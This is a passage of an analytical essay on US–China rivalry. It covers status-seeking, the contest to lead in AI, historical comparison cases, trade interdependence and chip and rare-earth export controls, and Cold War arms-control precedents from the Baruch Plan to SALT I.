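- **Social creativity** means excelling at something else, or presenting a supposed weakness as a strength. Xi's Global Civilization Initiative does this when it presents China's refusal to lecture other countries as a virtue.

A government can pursue all of these at once, but social competition is the most dangerous, and it can backfire. Germany started building a large navy in the 1890s partly to earn Britain's respect. According to the Belfer Center, the British responded by outbuilding the Germans and moving closer to France and Russia.

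Larson and Shevchenko concluded in *Status Seekers* (2010) that Washington needs help from China and Russia but can't win it by appealing to shared values, so it should take their concern with status seriously. *Challenges from Below* (2021) reports a common view among scholars that rising powers grow dissatisfied when established powers refuse to recognise them as equals. If they are right, formal recognition should matter to Beijing even when it brings no money or territory.

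The diplomacy of 2026 fits that prediction. According to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Beijing summit* (2026), Xi said at the May summit that he and Trump had agreed to build "constructive strategic stability", which he described as cooperation at the core, moderate competition, manageable differences and a commitment to peace. When friction arises, he added, "consultation on the basis of equality is the only correct choice". Global Times' *Charting a new future for China-US relations through a 'new positioning'* (2026), an editorial in a Communist Party newspaper, praised the Americans for a "more objective and equal approach" and quoted Trump's remark that the two countries were the most important and powerful in the world.

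Xi made his first state visit to Washington in eleven years that September. The two leaders then agreed on a relationship of strategic stability "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability based on respect, fairness and reciprocity* (2026). Trump has long used the words "fairness" and "reciprocity" about trade, while "respect" is closer to what Beijing has been asking for. Xi had sought a similar formula, "a new type of great power relations", from Barack Obama in 2013, but American officials soon stopped using the phrase. China's pursuit of such a formula for thirteen years would be hard to explain if only military and economic strength mattered.

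But the recognition hasn't settled the material disputes. In May Xi also warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. *Stable, constructive relations* (2026), an editorial published in the state weekly Beijing Review after the Washington visit, acknowledges that "structural inconsistencies" in the relationship remain unresolved.

It also matters whether Beijing wants equality or first place. Equality is possible, although the United States would have to give up its sole leadership. But if China sees equality as a step towards overtaking the United States, recognition as an equal will only delay the quarrel, because only one country can be first.

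### Why both governments want to lead in AI

In AI, China's stated aims go beyond equality. In 2017 its government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication, notes that the current five-year plan, which gives AI a central place, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". The publication also quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins" about the competition with China.

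Both governments expect AI to increase their power in many fields at once. The American *AI Action Plan* of 2025 assumes that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain economic and military advantages. War on the Rocks lists military uses that include analysing intelligence, recommending targets, steering autonomous weapons and doing routine office work. Unlike a new missile, which improves one part of an army, AI could improve nearly all of it, and the civilian economy as well. A government that thinks like Mearsheimer will therefore try to keep its rival from getting ahead in AI.

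The two countries are also competing for prestige. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, compares AI with the space race. People around the world took the Soviet satellite Sputnik and the American moon landing as evidence of which system worked better, though neither brought direct military or economic benefits. The report recommends that the United States seek "decisive technical superiority", on the grounds that near-equality with an uncooperative China would start a race to the bottom in safety and ethics.

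A Chinese strategist could use the same argument to conclude that only Chinese superiority is safe, and the two countries can't both be superior. "Whoever wins AI wins" also assumes that the race will end. The history in the CNAS report gives a reason to doubt that a lead would last, since America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was short-lived.

AI is only partly a positional good, meaning one whose value depends on how its owner compares with others. If a Chinese laboratory used AI to find a cancer drug, Americans could take the drug too. But the value of a military advantage depends on how far behind the other side is, which is the reasoning behind American controls on chip exports. Prestige depends on rank alone. Before the September summit, according to War on the Rocks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2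 AI powers in the world". Second place is more recognition than China used to get, but less than its government is aiming for in its plans.

### Japan, Vietnam and Britain

Because the United States and China differ in ideology and are also close in power, their relationship alone can't show whether ideology or the balance of power matters more. Cases where only one of these conditions holds are more useful.

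| Case | If power matters most | If status matters most | If ideological fear matters most | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Japan, 1980s | Limited rivalry, since Japan relied on American protection | Resentment as Japan neared first place | Little hostility between democracies | Bitter trade and technology disputes, but no military rivalry |
| US and Vietnam since 1995 | Good relations, since Vietnam is weaker and wary of China | Good relations, since Vietnam doesn't seek first place | Lasting distrust | Steadily closer relations |
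| Britain and the US, about 1895–1903 | Resistance, unless Britain had worse dangers elsewhere | Resistance to losing rank | Accommodation between similar systems | Britain gave way |

In the 1980s Japan was a democracy, an American ally and host to tens of thousands of American troops. Its car and chip makers were also beating American ones. The US government got Japan to limit car exports from 1981 and to open its chip market in 1986. In 1987 it put 100 per cent tariffs on some Japanese electronics because it thought Japan had broken the chip agreement. That summer, members of Congress took sledgehammers to a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, after a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. By the end of the decade, some polls found that more Americans worried about Japan's economy than about Soviet military power.

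In 1995, Japan's economy reached roughly 70 per cent the size of America's at market exchange rates, about the same as Mearsheimer's figure for China in 2021. Then Japanese growth stalled and American hostility faded, although Japan's political system hadn't changed. That is good evidence that a country can alarm Americans by approaching America's economic size, whatever its ideology. It is weaker evidence about war, because Japan had half of America's population, spent about 1 per cent of its national income on defence and depended on American protection. Its democracy may therefore not be why the dispute stayed economic.

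Vietnam is still a one-party communist state, and its leaders share many of Beijing's fears. In July 2023 the Vietnamese party leadership issued a confidential order, Directive 24, warning officials about foreign influence and civil society in language much like that of China's Document 9. Two months later the same leaders made the United States a "comprehensive strategic partner", the highest rank in Vietnamese diplomacy, which China already held. An American aircraft carrier had visited Da Nang in 2018, and the sharpest recent dispute, over Trump's tariffs in 2025, was about Vietnam's trade surplus. As with Mao's China in the 1970s, a difference in political systems has not been enough to produce a rivalry. But Vietnam is not strong enough to frighten Washington, so its example doesn't show what happens when a communist state is.

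Britain's retreat from the Western Hemisphere is the most encouraging of Allison's cases. In 1895 the United States intervened in a border dispute between Britain and Venezuela, and fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. Britain chose to give way. The Admiralty quietly left the American navy out of the Two-Power Standard, its rule that Britain should have as many battleships as the next two naval powers combined. By the end of 1903, Britain had accepted American supremacy from Venezuela to Alaska and received nothing in return.

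In *Safe Passage* (2017), Kori Schake argues that the transition from British to American dominance stayed peaceful because the two countries had come to see themselves as similar to each other and different from other countries. But Lord Salisbury, the prime minister for most of this period, regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced American power. The Belfer Center emphasises that Britain had nearer threats, an empire to defend and no strong ally in the Americas.

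Those conditions don't apply to the United States in Asia. It has capable allies there, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, and no enemy closer to home that would force it to make peace with China. So if Britain yielded for reasons of power, its example gives little cause to expect the United States to yield to China.

These cases count against ideology as the main cause of great-power rivalry. They don't rule out that ideology matters once two countries are close in power, because none of them involved near-equals with opposed political systems. The US–Soviet Cold War did, and it was the most dangerous rivalry of the nuclear age.

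### Would a democratic China still be a rival?

The best reason to think so is that many of China's aims are older than its present government. In 1947 the Nationalists, who ruled China before the communists, published the map behind Beijing's claims in the South China Sea. Taiwan, now a democracy, still claims islands there. A democratic China would probably want a strong navy and a leading AI industry too. Mearsheimer would add that Americans could never be sure what a newly elected Chinese government would do.

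Colby and Kaplan cite Russia as a warning that a country can give up communism and still be hostile to the West. They thought that by 2020 it might be more hostile than the Soviet Union had been in the 1980s. But the example supports the opposite argument, that ideology matters, at least as well. Relations were at their best in the early 1990s, when Russia was at its most democratic, and got much worse as Vladimir Putin dismantled its democracy.

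That argument begins with the party's fear of liberal ideas. Hudson Institute's *American Values and Interests in Strategic Competition* quotes Hal Brands, who thinks Chinese leaders worry about facing "a very powerful democracy", and not only a very powerful country. An elected Chinese government would not have that reason to fear the United States. Opposition parties, independent courts and a free press would also make China's intentions easier to read, which would weaken Mearsheimer's premise that states can't know what their rivals intend. Established democracies have also very rarely fought one another.

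The transition to democracy could be dangerous, however. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argue in *Electing to Fight* (2005) that newly democratising countries with elections but weak institutions are especially prone to war because politicians compete for nationalist votes. Taiwan would be an obvious issue for Chinese politicians to compete over.

A settled Chinese democracy would probably resemble the Japan of the 1980s, but with a much larger population and its own nuclear weapons. Americans would still resent losing markets to it, and Washington would still want to stay ahead in AI. But a democratic Chinese government that fell behind in AI would risk losing the next election, whereas the Communist Party may fear losing its hold on the country, which would probably lead it to take greater risks to avoid coming second.

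## How does an interdependent economy change the rivalry?

The United States and China compete for first place, but they trade with each other far more than the United States and the Soviet Union ever did. In about three weeks, they exchange as much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in all of 1979, the peak year for US–Soviet trade that decade, when the total was about $4.5 billion in goods, or roughly $20 billion at today's prices.

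| Partner and period | US exports ($bn) | US imports ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Share of all US goods trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1979 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.5 | about 1% |
| China, 2024 | 143 | 439 | 582 | about 11% |
| China, 2025 | 106 | 308 | 415 | about 7% |
| China, January–July 2025 | 65.1 | 194.0 | 259.1 | 7.8% |
| China, January–July 2026 | 65.2 | 156.4 | 221.6 | 6.3% |

The seven-month figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026). China's share has fallen by more than half since 2017, when it was about 16 per cent, but it is still more than five times the Soviet share in 1979.

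The fall has also slowed. Importers stocked up on Chinese goods early in 2025, before American tariffs on them reached 145 per cent that April, which makes the drop from 2025 to 2026 look steeper than it was. In June and July 2026 Americans bought $52 billion of goods from China, up from $45 billion in the same months of 2025. Tariffs had come down by then; the Supreme Court struck down many of them in February 2026, and most of the replacements are between 10 and 12.5 per cent, according to Cohen's *The U.S. trade deficit narrowed to $105.0 billion in September*.

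The separation has gone furthest in advanced technology. In the first seven months of 2026 the United States bought $26.7 billion of advanced technology products from China, down from $38.5 billion a year earlier. The 2026 figure was less than 4 per cent of US imports of such products.

Two economies are interdependent when cutting ties would be costly for both, and trade totals don't show that cost. About four-fifths of American sales to the Soviet Union in 1979 were farm products, and the Soviets sold the US goods like ammonia, metals and furs. Few Americans would have noticed if these imports had stopped. But a carmaker that can't get Chinese magnets has to stop its assembly line, even though magnets are a tiny part of US–China trade.

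### How the West kept its trade with Moscow small

The Soviet planned economy made few things that Western consumers wanted, and Western governments also restricted trade. In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed not to sell communist countries the weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses on its lists, and any member could veto an exception. The Toshiba subsidiary whose sales to Moscow enraged Congress in 1987 had broken CoCom's rules.

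In the 1950s China faced stricter trade controls than the Soviet Union. CoCom kept a longer list of restricted exports for China until Britain abandoned that list in 1957, and the United States banned nearly all trade with China from 1950 to 1971. The present interdependence is therefore fairly new and the result of government choices.

During détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s, the United States tried to trade more with the Soviet Union. In 1972 Nixon's government promised Moscow the same tariffs as most other countries paid. Congress responded with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975 and denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its sponsors were thinking above all of Soviet Jews. Moscow repudiated the trade agreement within days. The number of Jews it allowed to leave had already dropped from about 35,000 in 1973, and in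 1975 it was about 13,000. The same law applied to China, so American presidents had to renew China's normal tariffs every year until it joined the World Trade Organization.

Grain was the exception. After a bad harvest in 1972, Soviet buyers quietly bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop, and a later agreement committed them to regular purchases. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter withheld 17 million tonnes of grain. Argentina and other exporters sold the Soviets much of what they needed, American farmers were furious, and Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981. Moscow had run into the same problem around 1949, when it cut its shipments of manganese and chrome to the United States and American steelmakers found other suppliers.

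Reagan then quarrelled with his allies over a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to western Europe. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, he banned American companies from supplying the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign firms that used American technology, including European makers of turbines for the pumping stations. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts anyway. Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally in Europe, objected to the ban, and Europeans pointed out that Americans were still selling the Soviets grain. Reagan lifted the bans in November, and the Soviets finished the pipeline.

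Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States struggled to use trade as a weapon against the Soviet Union. It could deny the Soviets some advanced equipment as long as its allies agreed, but the two countries traded too little for either to hurt the other much by stopping.

### Chokepoints and surveillance

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why coercion of this kind has become easier. They argue that economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A bank, for example, joins the payment system that most other banks already use, which makes that system even more attractive to the next bank. A government can then use a hub against others if it has legal authority over the hub and laws that let it give orders to the companies there. Many liberals had expected global trade to spread power instead, because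 everybody would depend on many others.

A state that controls a network's hub can exploit it in two ways. It can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. Or it can cut an adversary off, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, has been used for both. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

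Carter's embargo failed by this standard because the world grain market had no hub, so the Soviets could buy elsewhere. The theory also explains why two countries can depend on each other and still be unequal, since the advantage lies with whoever controls the items that have no substitute. Farrell and Newman were writing mainly about American power and gave less attention to what happens when the target has a chokepoint too.

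### Chips for rare earths

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department required companies to get a licence before selling China the most advanced AI chips or much of the equipment for making them. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Washington claimed authority over chips that foreigners make with American technology, so the rule also applied to factories in Taiwan. Reagan made the same claim about turbines in 1982, but this time the allies cooperated. In 2023 Japan adopted its own controls, as did the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

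Beijing began to look for chokepoints of its own. In 2023 it required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military sensors. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China stopped selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

China's strongest leverage came from the rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Several go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and guided missiles. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply and makes most of the magnets, though the metals are not particularly scarce in the ground. On 4 April 2025, two days after Donald Trump announced new tariffs on nearly every country, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Within weeks Ford had to halt production at a factory in Chicago. Foreign companies also complained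 that Chinese officials wanted details of their products and customers before granting a licence, which gave Beijing new information about supply chains.

The two governments cut their tariffs in May 2025, but both soon went back to export controls. In September Washington extended its blacklist of Chinese companies to any firm at least half owned by companies on the list. On 9 October China announced that goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if rare earths from China made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Beijing copied this approach from the American rule on foreign-made chips. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and each side suspended its newest measure for a year.

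That truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster, reports that as part of the truce China is suspending a 24 per cent tariff on American goods while keeping a 10 per cent one. The two governments also created a Board of Trade in 2026 to choose $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction for lower tariffs. The board first met, by video, on 13 November.

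Three days after that meeting, and three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued another chip rule. Chinese companies had been training AI models on advanced chips in foreign data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. Under the new rule, described in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as total processing performance. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, counts for nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, far fewer than it takes to train a leading AI model.

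The rule uses both of Farrell and Newman's effects: it closes a chokepoint, and suppliers are expected to record whether the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the centre won't tell them, they must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need licences for the most advanced chips. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) links the rule to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China; CoCom also had trouble with smugglers.

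China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but had taken none by the time the presidents met. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later in November. An economist quoted in the article thought that restoring the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce.

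Since 2022, each government has been most successful when using its chokepoint to make the other suspend recent measures. China's controls didn't end the American restrictions on advanced chips, although Trump allowed sales of one fairly powerful model, Nvidia's H200, from December 2025. American tariffs didn't make Beijing abandon the licensing system it introduced in April 2025.

Using either chokepoint also weakens it, because a customer that has been cut off has a reason to pay for a second supplier, even an expensive one. In July 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed it a minimum price. China has told data centres that receive state money to use Chinese chips.

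### Does trade keep the peace?

In the debate published by Weiss and colleagues, Patricia Kim argues for restraint. She says economic and technological links make both sides vulnerable, which gives both a reason to keep relations stable. She asks how Washington would deter Chinese coercion, or win Chinese help with a common problem, once those links were gone. Her argument applies to AI. She asks what Washington could use to bargain for safeguards on a technology if China matched the United States in it without needing anything from the West.

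The truce gives her argument some support. In April 2025 the two governments had tariffs of more than 100 per cent on each other's goods, which would have ended most of their trade if they had lasted. Both governments backed down within about five weeks because factories on both sides were already suffering. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now describes the American aim as "de-risk, not to decouple" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But interdependence also made this quarrel possible, since neither government could otherwise have threatened the other's factories. It restrained a trade war, but nobody has yet seen whether it would restrain a leader considering an attack on Taiwan.

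Joseph Nye's position is more complicated than Kim's. In *China and America are not destined for war* (The Strategist, 2023), he argues that complete decoupling would be prohibitively expensive and that few American allies would join in. Yet he prefers to compare the rivalry to Europe in 1914 rather than to the Cold War. The countries that went to war in 1914 were among the most interdependent the world had seen, and they blundered into four years of world war when their leaders expected a short conflict in the Balkans.

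Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913. Lloyd's of London insured much of the German merchant fleet, and before the war it told a British defence committee that it would have to pay for German ships sunk by the Royal Navy. The journalist Norman Angell had become famous a few years earlier for arguing that modern economies were too entangled for a victor to profit from conquest. He said war was futile, though people often remember him as having said it was impossible. Governments went to war despite these ties, and the war did more to confirm Angell's argument than to refute it.

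Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu, in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), dispute the usual lesson of the First World War. They note that the war began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, whose economies were less closely tied than those of Britain, France and Germany. The more interdependent powers had settled several earlier crises without fighting, but their alliances pulled them into this war. If Gartzke and Lupu are right, 1914 is more relevant to the risk of war over Taiwan than to US–China trade, since the United States could be drawn into a war that began as a dispute between Beijing and Taipei.

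Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues that trade can calm a rivalry or inflame it, depending on whether leaders expect the trade to continue. A state that depends on others has a strong reason for peace if it expects the trade to last, but it may decide to fight before it gets weaker if it expects to be cut off. Japan, for example, was buying about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States when Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and it attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

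China's position is much less desperate than Japan's was. It can design and make its own chips, though not the best ones, and it has to consider American nuclear weapons. But if Copeland is right, the direction of American policy matters as well as its present severity. The Shenzhen meeting set no starting date for the Board of Trade's tariff cuts. The Democrats, who won control of Congress in November 2026, have signalled that they want stricter chip controls, and lawmakers are close to a deal to ban Chinese cars. China's latest tariff suspension lasts two months. Neither government can be confident of what it will be able to buy from the other in five years, so trade probably restrains them less than its volume suggests.

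Trade is not necessary for peace between nuclear powers, since Washington and Moscow avoided war without it. It may still help them avoid smaller confrontations, which is roughly what happened in 2025.

### Are trade and alliances forming blocs?

The Soviet Union did more than half of its trade with other communist countries, most of them members of Comecon, the organisation through which Moscow coordinated their planned economies. China has no comparable bloc. Its largest trading partners are the countries of southeast Asia, the European Union and the United States. Jessica Chen Weiss and Eun A Jo point out that China is the largest trading partner of more than 120 countries. These include Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American military protection. Economic blocs were one of Christensen's three marks of the Cold War, and none exist today by the standard of that period.

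However, trade and investment have shifted somewhat towards separate blocs. In *Changing Global Linkages* (2024), Gita Gopinath and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund sorted countries into a group leaning towards the United States, a group leaning towards China, and the rest. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, trade between the first two groups fell about 12 per cent relative to trade within them, and new foreign investment fell about 20 per cent on the same measure. They also found that countries outside both groups were serving as connectors between them, which had hardly happened in the early Cold War.

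American imports show how large this role has become. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reports that imports from Mexico, Vietnam, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand all reached records in July 2026. In the first seven months of that year, Americans bought more from Taiwan than from China. Imports from Vietnam were not far behind, at $150 billion, up from $106 billion a year earlier. Total U.S. imports of goods and services reached a record $426.6 billion in September, according to WAM's *US trade deficit narrows to US$105 billion in September* (2026), so the United States was not withdrawing from trade in general.

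Some of these goods still come indirectly from China. If a Vietnamese factory assembles a product mostly from Chinese parts, the United States still depends on China. But this explains only part of the increase. American imports of office machines, a category that includes computers, rose from $179 billion in the first seven months of 2025 to $338 billion in the same months of 2026. Much of that is equipment for AI data centres, which would have pushed up imports from Taiwan even without US tariffs on Chinese goods.

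The military side looks more like the Cold War. The United States leads the 32-member NATO alliance and has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. China's nearest equivalent is its partnership with Russia. Weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that their friendship had "no limits". China has since bought large amounts of Russian oil and sold Russia machine tools, electronics and drone parts, and in 2024 NATO called China a "decisive enabler" of the war. Yet neither country has promised to defend the other. China accounts for about a third of Russia's trade, while Russia accounts for only about 4 per cent of China's, so Russia is by far the more dependent partner. The partnership rests largely on a shared dislike of American power, but Xi and Putin still held a three-way meeting with Trump in Shenzhen.

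American allies don't behave like members of a closed bloc either. In January 2026 Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, and China agreed to cut its duties on Canadian canola. Trump's tariffs on Canada had made the Chinese market more attractive. Mexico instead put tariffs of up to 50 per cent on many Chinese goods, shortly before it was due to review its trade agreement with Washington.

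Governments restrict third countries most in advanced computing. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement in which it accepted that it might have to match American economic-security restrictions. The November 2026 chip rule still put it on the list of countries that need licences. A Malaysian company can sell palm oil to China and furniture to the United States without asking either government's permission, but if it runs a data centre with American chips, it now has to know which of its customers are Chinese and how much computing power they use.

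## How did Cold War enemies manage to cooperate against shared catastrophe?

The United States and the Soviet Union traded too little for commerce to restrain them, so they must have had other reasons to cooperate. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out those reasons in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In a passage quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019), they wrote that America's military relation with its potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides wanted to avoid a war that neither had chosen, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms race, and to limit the destruction if war came anyway. In an essay from the same period, later reprinted in the journal *Dædalus*, Schelling (2005) wrote, "We can both suffer losses, and this fact provides scope for cooperation."

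Suppose each side has 100 missiles at bases the other can locate, and one attacking missile can destroy one missile on the ground. Whoever fires first can disarm the other, so in a crisis each government has a reason to fire simply because it fears the other will. If the missiles are on submarines that nobody can find, firing first disarms no one, and both governments can wait. Each country is therefore safer when its enemy's weapons are hard to destroy. It is also safer when its enemy has firm control of them.

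Schelling and Halperin used "arms control" to mean any military cooperation between enemies, including hotlines as well as limits on weapons. Their argument didn't require either government to trust the other or give up its ideology. Khrushchev could justify the same bargains under the Soviet doctrine of peaceful coexistence. But a common interest isn't enough to produce an agreement, and the two governments' record of cooperation was uneven.

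| Year | Step | What it limited | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan (never adopted) | All national work on atomic weapons | International ownership and inspection |
| 1963 | Hotline | Nothing | No check needed |
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own instruments |
| 1967–80 | Smallpox eradication | Nothing military | Searches for remaining cases |
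| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | International inspectors in states without them |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Making and storing germ weapons | No inspections |
| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Dangerous manoeuvres by ships and aircraft | Crews' reports and yearly naval meetings |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against missiles | Satellites |
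| 1972 | SALT I interim agreement | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites |
| 1987 | Nuclear risk-reduction centres | Nothing | No check needed |

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with advice from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

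Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, made it harsher. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), he removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, threatened violators with swift punishment, and put a survey of Soviet resources at the beginning, so Moscow would have had to reveal its secrets before Washington gave up anything. Henry Wallace, Truman's own Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans didn't know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium the country had. Baruch was asking the Soviets to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

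Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months. Each country would punish its own violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, Washington was negotiating only for propaganda, and historians think Moscow never expected its plan to succeed. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The proposals failed because Moscow could still veto them in the Security Council.

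Stalin's papers show that much of this was posturing. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes how in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for having no controls. But in August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb and had understood that Truman would not either.

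Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that fewer causes would have been enough. Two of the obstacles would have troubled even friendlier governments. Any plan had to proceed in stages, and each stage favoured one side. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, because inspectors who could find hidden bomb factories could also pass on their locations to bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe think equal forces would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to identify, though they count this among their "distant counterfactuals". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons scholars draw from the episode, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues reached a related conclusion, that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

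### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. Moscow had proposed better communication between leaders that July, but only as part of a programme for general disarmament, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After the crisis, the two governments treated communication as a separate issue, and they signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* attributes the timing to the crisis. The line carried typed messages, and each side wrote in its own language, so no interpreter had to translate a leader's words on the spot.

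The test ban took eight years to negotiate. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific, exploded with nearly twice the expected force, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Governments around the world demanded an end to testing, but American experts doubted that they could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without visiting the site. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* describes how scientists from both blocs designed a monitoring network in 1958, with up to 180 posts on land and 10 on ships, and agreed that some suspicious tremors would require inspections. Washington eventually lowered its demand to seven inspections a year, but Moscow would accept no more than three.

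Meanwhile, both sides had stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty. Burr and Montford (2003) point out in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that advocates of testing in both countries wanted to resume. The Soviet Union did so in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

The two governments never agreed on whether to allow three inspections or seven. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a treaty that would leave out underground tests and ban only the tests that each side could already detect from outside the other's territory. He had rejected the same idea a year before. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the treaty within ten days.

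The treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, since both countries tested more after 1963, underground, than they had before. Some of these tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, which the treaty forbade, but neither government wanted to lose the treaty over a leak. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), American officials knew of Soviet "technical violations", but a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both governments public criticism.

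### Limits that a satellite could count

In August 1967 the American and Soviet governments presented identical drafts of a Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the final text, opened for signature in 1968, five states could keep nuclear weapons for the time being, and every other member promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The two superpowers promised to negotiate towards disarmament but accepted no inspection of their own nuclear weapons factories. They could cooperate easily because the treaty mostly restrained other countries, including West Germany, which Moscow feared and Washington had committed to defend.

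The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 was a more modest bargain between the two navies. Their ships had been shadowing each other at close range, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep their distance and forbade them to simulate attacks by pointing guns at passing ships. Naval officers from both sides met every year to discuss complaints, so they could settle most of these without involving politicians.

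The ABM Treaty, signed the next day, applied Schelling's reasoning to defences. A government that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first and rely on its defences to stop the weakened reply. So the treaty limited each side to two defended sites, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptors at each. The SALT I interim agreement froze land-based launchers for long-range missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate limits for submarines. The United States accepted fewer because it had more long-range bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads on one missile. But SALT I didn't limit warheads, so both countries put more of them on the missiles they were allowed, and their totals rose steeply in the 1970s.

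Neither government let inspectors in, so each used satellites to check on the other. The United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from space since August 1960, and within about a year the pictures showed that the Soviets had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared. By 1972 the Soviets had similar satellites. In both agreements the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide what they were meant to count. Silos, submarines and large radars are hard to conceal. In 1983 an American satellite found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in a place where the ABM Treaty didn't allow one. Moscow denied the violation for years before admitting it in 1989.

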